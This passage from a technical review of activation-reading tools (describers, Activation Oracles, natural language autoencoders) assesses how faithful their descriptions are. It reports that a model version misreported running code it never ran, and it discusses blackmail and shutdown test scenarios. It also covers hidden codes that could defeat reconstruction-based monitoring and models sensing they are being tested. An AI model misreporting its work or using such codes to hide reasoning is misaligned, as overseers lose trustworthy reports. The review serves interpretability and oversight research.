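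On the original version, the trained describer named the right country 72% of the time with Llama and 100% of the time with Ministral. On the shuffled version, these figures fell to 3% and 1%. On the fantasy version, the describer scored zero on all six attributes with both models, and patching did no better.

The describer scored low on the shuffled version. Li and colleagues compared its answers with the attributes from the original version, which this target model had never learned, and the countries matched 94% of the time. The describer had recovered the name and answered with the country the name suggested, even though the target had learned a different one.

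They also ran the reverse test, in which a describer trained on an extended fantasy dataset described activations from an ordinary Llama that had no knowledge of that world. A faithful describer should have scored zero. Instead, the trained describer gave the dataset's answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and patching did so 24% to 50% of the time. These answers came from the describer's own knowledge but were presented as the target's.

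When a describer has more knowledge than the target model, its descriptions can attribute knowledge to the target that only the describer has. This is the most worrying result for anyone who uses a describer to audit a model, because the usual advice is to choose a capable describer for its more informative descriptions.

### How much the PersonaQA results prove

Some of the scores are too high because guessing was easy. The extended fantasy dataset has at most ten possible answers for each attribute. Patching inserted each activation at every layer of the describer in turn, and an answer counted as correct if any of the outputs contained it. If each output named one of n possible answers at random, the chance that at least one of k outputs was right would be

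1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With ten possible answers and 32 outputs, this chance is 97%. The real chance is much lower because the outputs resemble each other and many don't name any of the possible answers.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on the shuffled version, where patching had scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games. They asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times without any activations and counted a question as correct if any reply was right. Llama scored 19% on both, so most of patching's apparent success came from having many attempts. On the fantasy version, one reply was counted as correct only because the right answer happened to appear inside a longer word.

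Guessing also inflates the scores of the describer that knew more than its target. But an ordinary Llama has never encountered these invented foods and sports, so the answer came from the describer whether it remembered a particular person or picked a food at random from the fantasy world.

A more serious objection is that the target's activations may not have contained the facts. The fantasy target had learned them, since it completed prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" correctly 86% of the time. But the describer received activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and a model can process that sentence without retrieving the person's country. If the target hadn't retrieved it, a faithful describer should score zero. This objection doesn't excuse the shuffled results, though, because the describer should not have reported a country if the vectors contained none.

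A probe could show whether the activations contained the facts, but Li and colleagues' probe is too weak to settle the question. They trained it on 160 people and tested it on 40 others. Each activation had 4,096 numbers, and they stopped the fitting after only five iterations. The probe's accuracy averaged 25% across the six attributes, each of which had at most ten possible answers. A describer that had learned about the same fantasy world averaged 24%, so these figures don't show that the activations contained information the describer missed.

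The experiments also used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the trained describer was trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions. Larger models and more varied training might give better results.

One of Li and colleagues' additional tests suggests that a describer can learn something new from the target. The target had learned the shuffled facts, and its prompt listed a person's attributes without the name and ended with "Their name is". The describer had learned the original facts, so it associated those attributes with the wrong people. Patching from the target's last two layers still recovered part of the right name 14% of the time, though never the full name. When the target had also learned the original facts, the figure was zero.

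Li and colleagues attribute this to the choice of prompt and the two models' shared weights. By the target's last layers, its next word is nearly determined, so the describer may only have to copy it. That word is still information from the target, but anyone could get it by letting the target finish the sentence.

### What oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues responded to this criticism by testing Activation Oracles on their own version of the shuffled dataset, with 100 invented people. They trained each oracle on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned the invented facts through fine-tuning. The oracles' training data included neither those facts nor any activations from the copy.

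For three open-weight models, accuracy on open questions rose from about 5% with an untrained describer to about 14% with one trained on the full mixture. Accuracy reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model.

These results are better than the near-zero scores Li and colleagues found, and the oracle can't have learned the answers beforehand. But at 14% accuracy, about six answers in seven are wrong, and guessing explains some of the correct ones. Often only three to five of the 100 people share an attribute, so always giving the same answer would be right about 3% to 5% of the time, and more often for a popular attribute. The simplest control would be to run the oracle on activations from the original model, which never learned the facts, and measure how often the oracle still names the right food or sport.

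Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the task may be harder than it looks because the fine-tuned target models' own knowledge was brittle. These models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models they were describing. This favours the oracles, since a model can hold information that it fails to use when a question takes an unfamiliar form.

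Models trained to hide a single word give stronger evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes experiments with copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained to use one secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it. An oracle trained only on the original model recovered the exact word 93% of the time when the copy was giving hints.

The hints would help any reader guess the word, so this figure alone doesn't show that the oracle found anything beyond the text. But recovery remained strong when the copy wrote controlled text with few or no clues. The oracle had more trouble recovering the word from copies that had learned to refuse all questions about it. The secret-word models are an easy case because training on one word leaves a strong trace in the activations. A fact learned from a few documents would probably leave a much weaker trace.

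AObench, Bauer and colleagues' set of tests for oracles, includes a control for text inversion. They give the oracle activations from identical words that follow different earlier passages, and check whether its answers differ. An oracle that recovered only those words would answer the same way each time. Their new training recipe substantially improved scores on this test. The test is useful, but a difference could still come from the earlier passage, since attention carries information from it to the later words.

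A better comparison gives a text-only reader everything that the target model has read. Bauer and colleagues did this when they asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from about 20 tokens, the original oracle matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text, and with 50 it did better. But the oracle had the advantage of training on questions about activations. In the one comparison where a text-only model had the same training, that model did about as well as the oracle.

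Li and colleagues propose a cleaner test, in which researchers would collect inputs that the target and the describer answer differently, then check whether the describer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations. The describer's own knowledge would lead it to the wrong answer on these inputs, so a high score would be hard to explain without privileged information.

### How the question changes the answer

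The describer also takes information from the question. This matters because someone investigating an unfamiliar model has to decide what to ask, usually without knowing which wordings work.

Li and colleagues had Claude reword each question in four ways that kept its meaning. The trained describer's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points on average. Patching's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but patching from a single layer was right only about one time in ten to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Results on individual tasks changed much more. One rewording of the question about which country a food comes from cut performance by as much as 60%.

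In one example, the target had read a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. The trained describer answered "the fifty-cent coin" when asked about the country's "official currency", but correctly answered "the New Zealand dollar" when asked about its "monetary unit". The activations were identical, so whether the describer repeated the input or used its knowledge of New Zealand depended only on the question's wording.

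Oracles have the same problem. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a check in which the target model had already stated whether to walk or drive, and the activations included the words in which it did so. The oracle should have found this easy. With the activations unchanged, its success depended on the question:

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
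| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The paper attributes the difference to the oracle's training, which included yes-or-no questions like the last one but nothing like the open question. It recommends testing every wording on a case with a known answer before treating a failure as meaningful. That is good advice, but the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because guessing between two options would produce 11 or more correct answers out of 16 about one time in ten.

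Listing the possible answers can help when the list is long enough that a guess is unlikely to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on secret-word tests with four oracles. Listing the candidate words and having the oracle score each one was the best way to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it gave higher accuracy than free answers for every oracle. Without a list, agreement among 20 sampled answers worked best. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless.

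Giving the oracle a list of possible answers works only if the right answer is on it. Someone looking for an unexpected goal in a model can't list the possibilities in advance, and an oracle that has to choose from a list will pick an option even if the vector supports none of them.

Leading questions are worse because they supply an answer that the describer can adopt. When Li and colleagues added a false suggestion to each question, either tentatively ("I think the official currency is...") or firmly ("The official currency must be..."), accuracy fell further than with neutral rewordings, especially for the trained describer. In the New Zealand example, it rejected the tentative suggestion that the currency was the forint, but when told that the currency must be the shekel, it replied that the official currency "is indeed the Shekel". It was more likely to reject a false claim about a well-known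 country such as the United States than one about Ukraine, which suggests that it was checking the claim against its own knowledge.

A question such as "Why is the model hiding its real goal?" could mislead a describer in the same way, because it presupposes a hidden goal. A describer trained on many stories about deceptive machines can easily supply one. It would be safer to ask what the model is trying to do, and to ask the same question about activations from a model known to have no hidden goal.

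The wording of the question also affects published scores. For each of their tests on models with secrets, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret has no validation prompts to choose with. For yes-or-no questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, which they found much less sensitive to phrasing than accuracy.

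### Blind spots that training creates

One might expect an oracle to get better at reading a fine-tuned model if its training includes activations from that model. The experiments in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found the opposite. The researchers used five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book") and trained a separate oracle on each model that was hiding one. They then compared how often different oracles could name a model's secret word. These are the results for models that had learned to give hints and whose fine-tuning data contained nothing else:

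| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The last row shows a specific blind spot as well as a more general decline. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find other words in other models. The researchers also fine-tuned models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On these models, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. All the oracles did worse, and differed less from each other, on models that had learned to refuse questions about the word.

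A linear probe on the oracle's late-layer activations could still identify the secret word far more often than chance, so the oracle hadn't lost the information. But the word became less and less accessible as the activations approached the output, and the oracle often confidently gave a different word. Removing the weights that training had added to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle restored the probability of the right word more than removing them from any other group of layers did.

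A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word as background. The "leaf" model's activations contained a trace of "leaf" throughout training, whatever the question was about, and the trace almost never helped with an answer. If this is right, the oracle is most likely to overlook whatever is always present in its training activations, which for an auditor could include a goal or habit that affects everything a model does.

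So far the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and five common nouns, so the effect may not appear with other models or more complicated secrets. The evidence is still a reason for caution about training oracles directly on activations from fine-tuned models, which Bauer and colleagues suggest as future work to make oracles better at spotting what fine-tuning changed. Researchers who try this should test the oracle on the models that supplied its training activations, using secrets they planted themselves.

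## Natural language autoencoders: checking a description by rebuilding the vector

Bauer and colleagues could not use rewards to improve their oracle's descriptions, because they had no reliable way to tell a good one from a bad one.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that scores descriptions automatically. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model turns an activation into text and a second turns the text back into an activation. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. The method requires no questions or labelled activations. However, a false description can still score well, because the score measures how much of the activation the text preserves.

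### The round trip

The method starts from three copies of the target model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second becomes the describer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the activation verbalizer. Its prompt is always the same and contains an instruction to write four or five snippets of text about a vector, with a placeholder where the vector goes. The researchers rescale the activation to a fixed length before inserting it at the placeholder, so the describer, like an oracle, receives only the activation's direction.

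The third copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which was two-thirds of the way through the model in the main tests. The reconstructor reads the description, and a simple learned map turns the reconstructor's vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Training minimises the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the describer's text and AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from it. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them.

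The usual way to report the result is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. If it returns (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each squared error is 0.4 and the FVE is only 0.2, even though each rebuilt vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 can therefore be much worse than one with an FVE of 0.8.

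### Training the pair

A fresh copy of the target model outputs nonsense when given a late-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never encountered such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cutoff. For a passage of Korean history cut off partway through the word "Joseon", Claude wrote that the name had to be completed and that the text was a formal chronicle. The describer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

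Claude never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this brings unknown biases into the descriptions. But when they left out the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE kept rising.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the describer can't, because the error can't be passed back through a choice of words. It learns by trial instead:

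1. The describer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one.
3. Each description's reward is its squared error with a minus sign in front.
4. Training makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The reconstructor takes one step towards a smaller error on the same descriptions.

If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the describer becomes more likely to write the last one and less likely to write the first. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

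FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by roughly the same amount.

Other developers have reached similar figures on open-weight models. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the independent developer ceselder, reports one run, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, reports another.

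| Target model | FVE after warm start | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (ceselder) | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (the Alignment Forum post) | 0.61 | 0.70 |

In the last run, most of the final FVE was already there before reinforcement learning began.

### How much depends on the warm start

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, called *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. Chalnev's describer and reconstructor are adapters on Qwen3-8B, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt vectors, which reached about 0.8.

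Chalnev's version differs mainly in its warm start, which used questions from Pan and colleagues and had the describer predict nearby tokens. As a result, the finished describer's output is mostly a guess at the text around the activation. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles.

Even so, when Chalnev compared the vector rebuilt from a description with 1,000 activations, the closest was the original activation 95.7% of the time. "Sarah" and "marbles" are wrong, but apparently close enough to "Alice" and "apples" to identify the original. Chalnev takes this as confirmation that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

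*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the warm start by changing the summaries Claude writes. In one experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The describer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, mentions of Carthage fell to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 steps. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning removes material unrelated to the activation.

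In the other, more troubling experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but deliberately false. After a warm start on these summaries, the FVE was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for normal summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning it had reached 0.68, close to the normal run's 0.70, although nearly all of the describer's claims were still false.

One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor may also have learned what kind of falsehood goes with what kind of text. A description can therefore be almost entirely wrong and still produce an FVE of about 0.7.

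### Whether the text becomes more informative

Since FVE can't settle this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe one of them in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The squares always mark the right answer or always mark a wrong one, and the description should reveal which.

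Performance improved during training for all three Claude models, though some of the gains were small. On a classification task, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from 83% to 86%. The Opus autoencoder had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor way to compare autoencoders for different models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results therefore don't show that the descriptions contain information that couldn't be inferred from the text.

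Bazzani and Mossing designed a test that comes closer to showing this. They chose three facts that a model might use to predict the next word but is unlikely to have learned to report: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B answered questions about these facts from either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking each question.

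This information is only partly privileged under Li and colleagues' definition. Questioning Qwen didn't reveal it, but it was in the text, where Claude Opus 4.8 found it much more reliably than Qwen did. The warm start may also have trained the describer to mention features such as period and style, which Qwen would otherwise ignore.

More training doesn't always improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs and found that every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became better at revealing a secret word that the target had learned to hide, but worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Reconstruction kept improving throughout. Since a description has limited room, training probably replaces details that are useful to an auditor with others that help more in rebuilding the vector. Chen (2026)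 found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details.

When Qwen3-8B got a question wrong after a misleading hint, the descriptions after 500 steps were no better at revealing whether the hint was responsible than those after 100. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about this. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar test on two other models, in which a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. In those models, at least, the descriptions omitted information that the activations contained.

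Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether autoencoder training teaches a general skill at reading activations. They fine-tuned the Opus describer to answer questions, as an oracle does. It did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier training on activations, but more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help. A copy first trained to predict the preceding text, which is simpler and takes less compute, often did about as well.

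### Hidden codes

Training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor rebuild the vector, so the describer could make reconstruction easy by copying out the input. Descriptions are under 500 tokens, too short to hold many of the inputs in full, but they do sometimes quote whole sentences.

A worse possibility is that the two models develop a private code, with information hidden in punctuation, word choice or the order of the points. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French keeps the meaning, and these changes caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Rewriting a description to remove contradictions or cutting it to two or three sentences caused much larger drops, but those changes also remove content.

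These results make a code based on wording or order unlikely, but they don't rule out one in which words consistently mean something else. Suppose the describer wrote "Paris" for vectors that encode Rome and "Rome" for vectors that encode Paris, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. A paraphrase or a French translation would keep the names, so the FVE would hardly change, but the description would mislead human readers.

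Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect this. If σ is any consistent, reversible relabelling of texts, the describer can write σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor can undo the relabelling before it starts:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The rebuilt vector is exactly the same, and so is the score. This proves that such a code is possible, but a warm start on ordinary English makes it less likely.

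Denamganaï also looked for private codes in two released autoencoders, using a reconstructor that had never trained with the describer. If the describer and its own reconstructor share a code, an outside reconstructor should do worse with the text. The task was to pick out the true account of a conversation from similar false ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did at least as well as the describer's own. For Gemma 3 12B, the describer's own reconstructor did better when the true account appeared in its original wording, which suggests that this pair had developed some conventions of its own.

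### Editing a description to change what the model writes

Many of the most interesting descriptions concern the target model's plans or beliefs, which no one can check against the input text. One way to test such a description is to edit it, turn the edited version into a vector, and use that vector to change the target's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two vectors, and added it to the activation at the line break:

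h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a vector with roughly the expected effect. It is weaker evidence that Opus had been planning to write "rabbit". As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, a vector representing mice might make a model write about mice regardless of what it had been planning. A stricter test is to replace the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had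 earlier located the planning.

A second experiment addresses the objection about mice. A line of code in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus usually replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did mention that even numbers would be rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector of the same kind. The edit didn't name the new answer, so it probably affected how Opus represented the reward. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

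### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and Opus answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the word with "champagne". This suggests that "vodka" did not cause the switch.

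The same pattern appeared in five conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions kept mentioning the language Opus would eventually use, long before it replied, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. They seemed to show Opus treating the user as a non-native speaker whose "real" language it had to work out.

This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in Russian, the model would learn to associate faint signs that an English text's writer spoke Russian with a Russian reply. They searched the data and found examples of this kind.

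This is the most convincing of the case studies, because the descriptions led to something people could check without relying on any model. Asking an oracle would have been less useful, since nobody would have thought to ask whether Opus believed the user was Russian. But this is only one success, and there is no count of how often descriptions have suggested causes that turned out to be wrong. The researchers also don't report retraining the model without the faulty examples, which would have shown whether those examples caused the behaviour.

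### Whether a model takes itself to be tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

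To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated a description at each of 50 random tokens in every Opus response. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark, and they flagged a conversation if at least one did. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 97%.

No one can observe what Opus believed, so the researchers changed three things that should affect its belief and checked whether the measure changed too.

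First, they compared tests with real use. These are some of the rates, from their paper and from Anthropic's summary of it:

| Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4% is two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations. Ten of the 16 tests examined had rates above 5%, and in seven of those Opus never mentioned being tested. In the blackmail scenario, however, Opus mentioned the test openly more often than the descriptions did. The 50 sampled tokens could easily miss a brief remark in a response of several thousand tokens. But even descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't mention a test, which sampling can't explain.

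Second, the researchers steered Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested, using the difference between its activations on a prompt that described a test and one that did not. On all six tests, steering towards the idea raised the rate and steering away lowered it, even on MMLU and GPQA, two question-answering benchmarks on which Opus never mentioned being tested. They also reanalysed nine safety tests on which Opus had been steered away from the idea. In six, the rate was already close to zero, and in the other three it fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

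Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. For example, one chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the descriptions can reveal awareness that the model doesn't express. All three results fit this conclusion, but the first and third have another possible explanation. The judge counted phrases such as "GPQA-style question" as awareness. A describer that can recognize GPQA questions could recover the gist of the question from the activation and add the name itself, even if Opus hadn't connected the question to GPQA. It would then mention tests more often on real benchmarks and less often on rewritten ones. The researchers think a describer is less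 able to make this inference because it receives a single activation, not the whole text, but they call this speculation.

Steering is harder to explain in this way because it changes the activations directly. It shows that the describer can report the idea of a test when someone has put that idea in the activations, but it doesn't show that the rates without steering are right.

The researchers warn that the percentages are not calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that Opus believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The rule that one description is enough makes the figures especially sensitive to the number of tokens. Suppose every description has a 0.6% chance of being flagged, independently of the others. With 50 tokens per conversation, the share of conversations flagged would be

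1 − 0.994⁵⁰ = 26%

With 300 tokens and the same model, it would be 84%. The figures are therefore useful for comparing tests that use the same number of tokens.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 avoids this problem by reporting the share of 300 sampled tokens whose descriptions indicated awareness. It compares this measure with a set of probes and with a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation was a test. On all three measures, tests scored higher than real use, and more suspicious scenarios scored higher than less suspicious ones. But the measures agreed only weakly about individual conversations. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different kinds of awareness or may be noisy. Until someone finds out which, a high score on one measure is weak evidence about any particular conversation.

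Anthropic now uses descriptions mainly to find conversations that deserve a closer look. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated investigator that reads conversations flagged by monitoring, along with descriptions of the model's activations, and looks for differences between the two. People then review what it finds. In one conversation, an early version of the model had no way to run code but reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Descriptions of the activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". The conversation alone showed that the claim was false. The descriptions added evidence that the model knew this, although a describer could also have worked out from the context that the claim was false.

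### What it costs

Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 graphics processors, or about 576 processor-hours. That doesn't include the warm start, which requires Claude to write many summaries. The Activation Oracle for the larger Llama 3.3 70B needed less than a sixth as many processor-hours, though on newer processors.

A trained autoencoder can be used on more than one model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, with little loss in FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues informally observed the same thing with versions of Claude.

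The autoencoder also takes a lot of compute to use, because it generates about 500 tokens for each description. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million generated tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to do this for longer conversations. This rules out reading everything a model produces during training, which a probe might be able to do. Auditors therefore have to sample tokens, and they can miss anything that appears at only a few.

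Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and described the average. With groups of 16, a 10,000-token conversation needs 625 descriptions instead of 10,000. How well this works depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. When Qwen3-8B invented a fact or a status report, signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the group became larger than the passage. Signs of a secret word appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply, and descriptions of larger groups revealed the word less often. Training the autoencoder on averaged activations made it better at finding secret words in large groups.

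## How often autoencoder descriptions are false, and why

Many of the claims in a natural language autoencoder's descriptions are about the target model's input text, so anyone with that text can check them. For open-weight models, most of these claims are wrong or invented. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better, but it still gets most names and details wrong.

### Checking claims against the text

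Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on texts resembling pretraining data. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the checkable claims in each description, judged whether the text supported them, and sorted them by how specific they were.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
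| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | A phrase supposedly quoted from the text | 24% |

False claims are usually related to the text's topic. One description of a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, although the text never mentioned it. A describer that had recovered only the general subject might well produce this detail from general knowledge of Korean history.

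Haiku put some claims in the wrong category. The 64% is also less impressive than it looks because broad claims are easy to get right. For example, "formal historical writing" fits thousands of texts. A harder test is whether a reader can use a description to tell the text it describes from a similar one.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested this on open models with pairs of similar texts that give different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but differ on who lent the book. A judge model had to choose between the two answers from a description alone. Without a description, it gave the right answer a probability of 50%. Descriptions written after the warm start raised the geometric mean of this probability to 60–67%, depending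 on the target model, and descriptions from late in training raised it to 68–82%. So the descriptions contain information beyond the topic, and training adds to it.

Even so, most claims in the descriptions are unsupported. Lek and colleagues had the judge check descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released. They counted a claim as unsupported if the text contradicted it or gave no basis for it.

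| Target model | Unsupported claims | Share of the description they take up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 57% |

According to one text in these tests, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gave someone's real name, but the names in it were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Descriptions with errors like these can still be useful. The judge used descriptions from the same four autoencoders to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates, and was right at least 96% of the time.

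### Recurrence and deletion

Readers need a way to decide which claims to believe, especially when they have no text to check the claims against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two ways to do this.

They first checked whether claims recurred, by describing each of the last ten tokens of a text and counting how often the claims in the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if neighbouring vectors have much in common while the false details vary from one description to the next. But checking for recurrence can't catch a mistake that the describer makes every time. If ten vectors in a row encode "Korean royal records" and the describer always adds the name of the same wrong chronicle, that false claim will appear in all ten descriptions.

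For the other check, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstructor rebuilt the vector. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right topic hurt it more than deleting an irrelevant one. But the pattern was so noisy in individual descriptions that they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

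Repetition is probably one reason. If a description mentions Korea four times, deleting one mention will hardly affect the rebuilt vector, whether or not the claim is true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims instead of deleting them. For each specific claim, Dingeto substituted a different one of the same kind and calculated

Δ = r(original description) − r(description with one claim changed)

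Here r is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original vectors, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the average similarity to an unrelated vector. A claim counts as grounded if Δ is above a threshold. In the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, r was 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised this to 4.2%.

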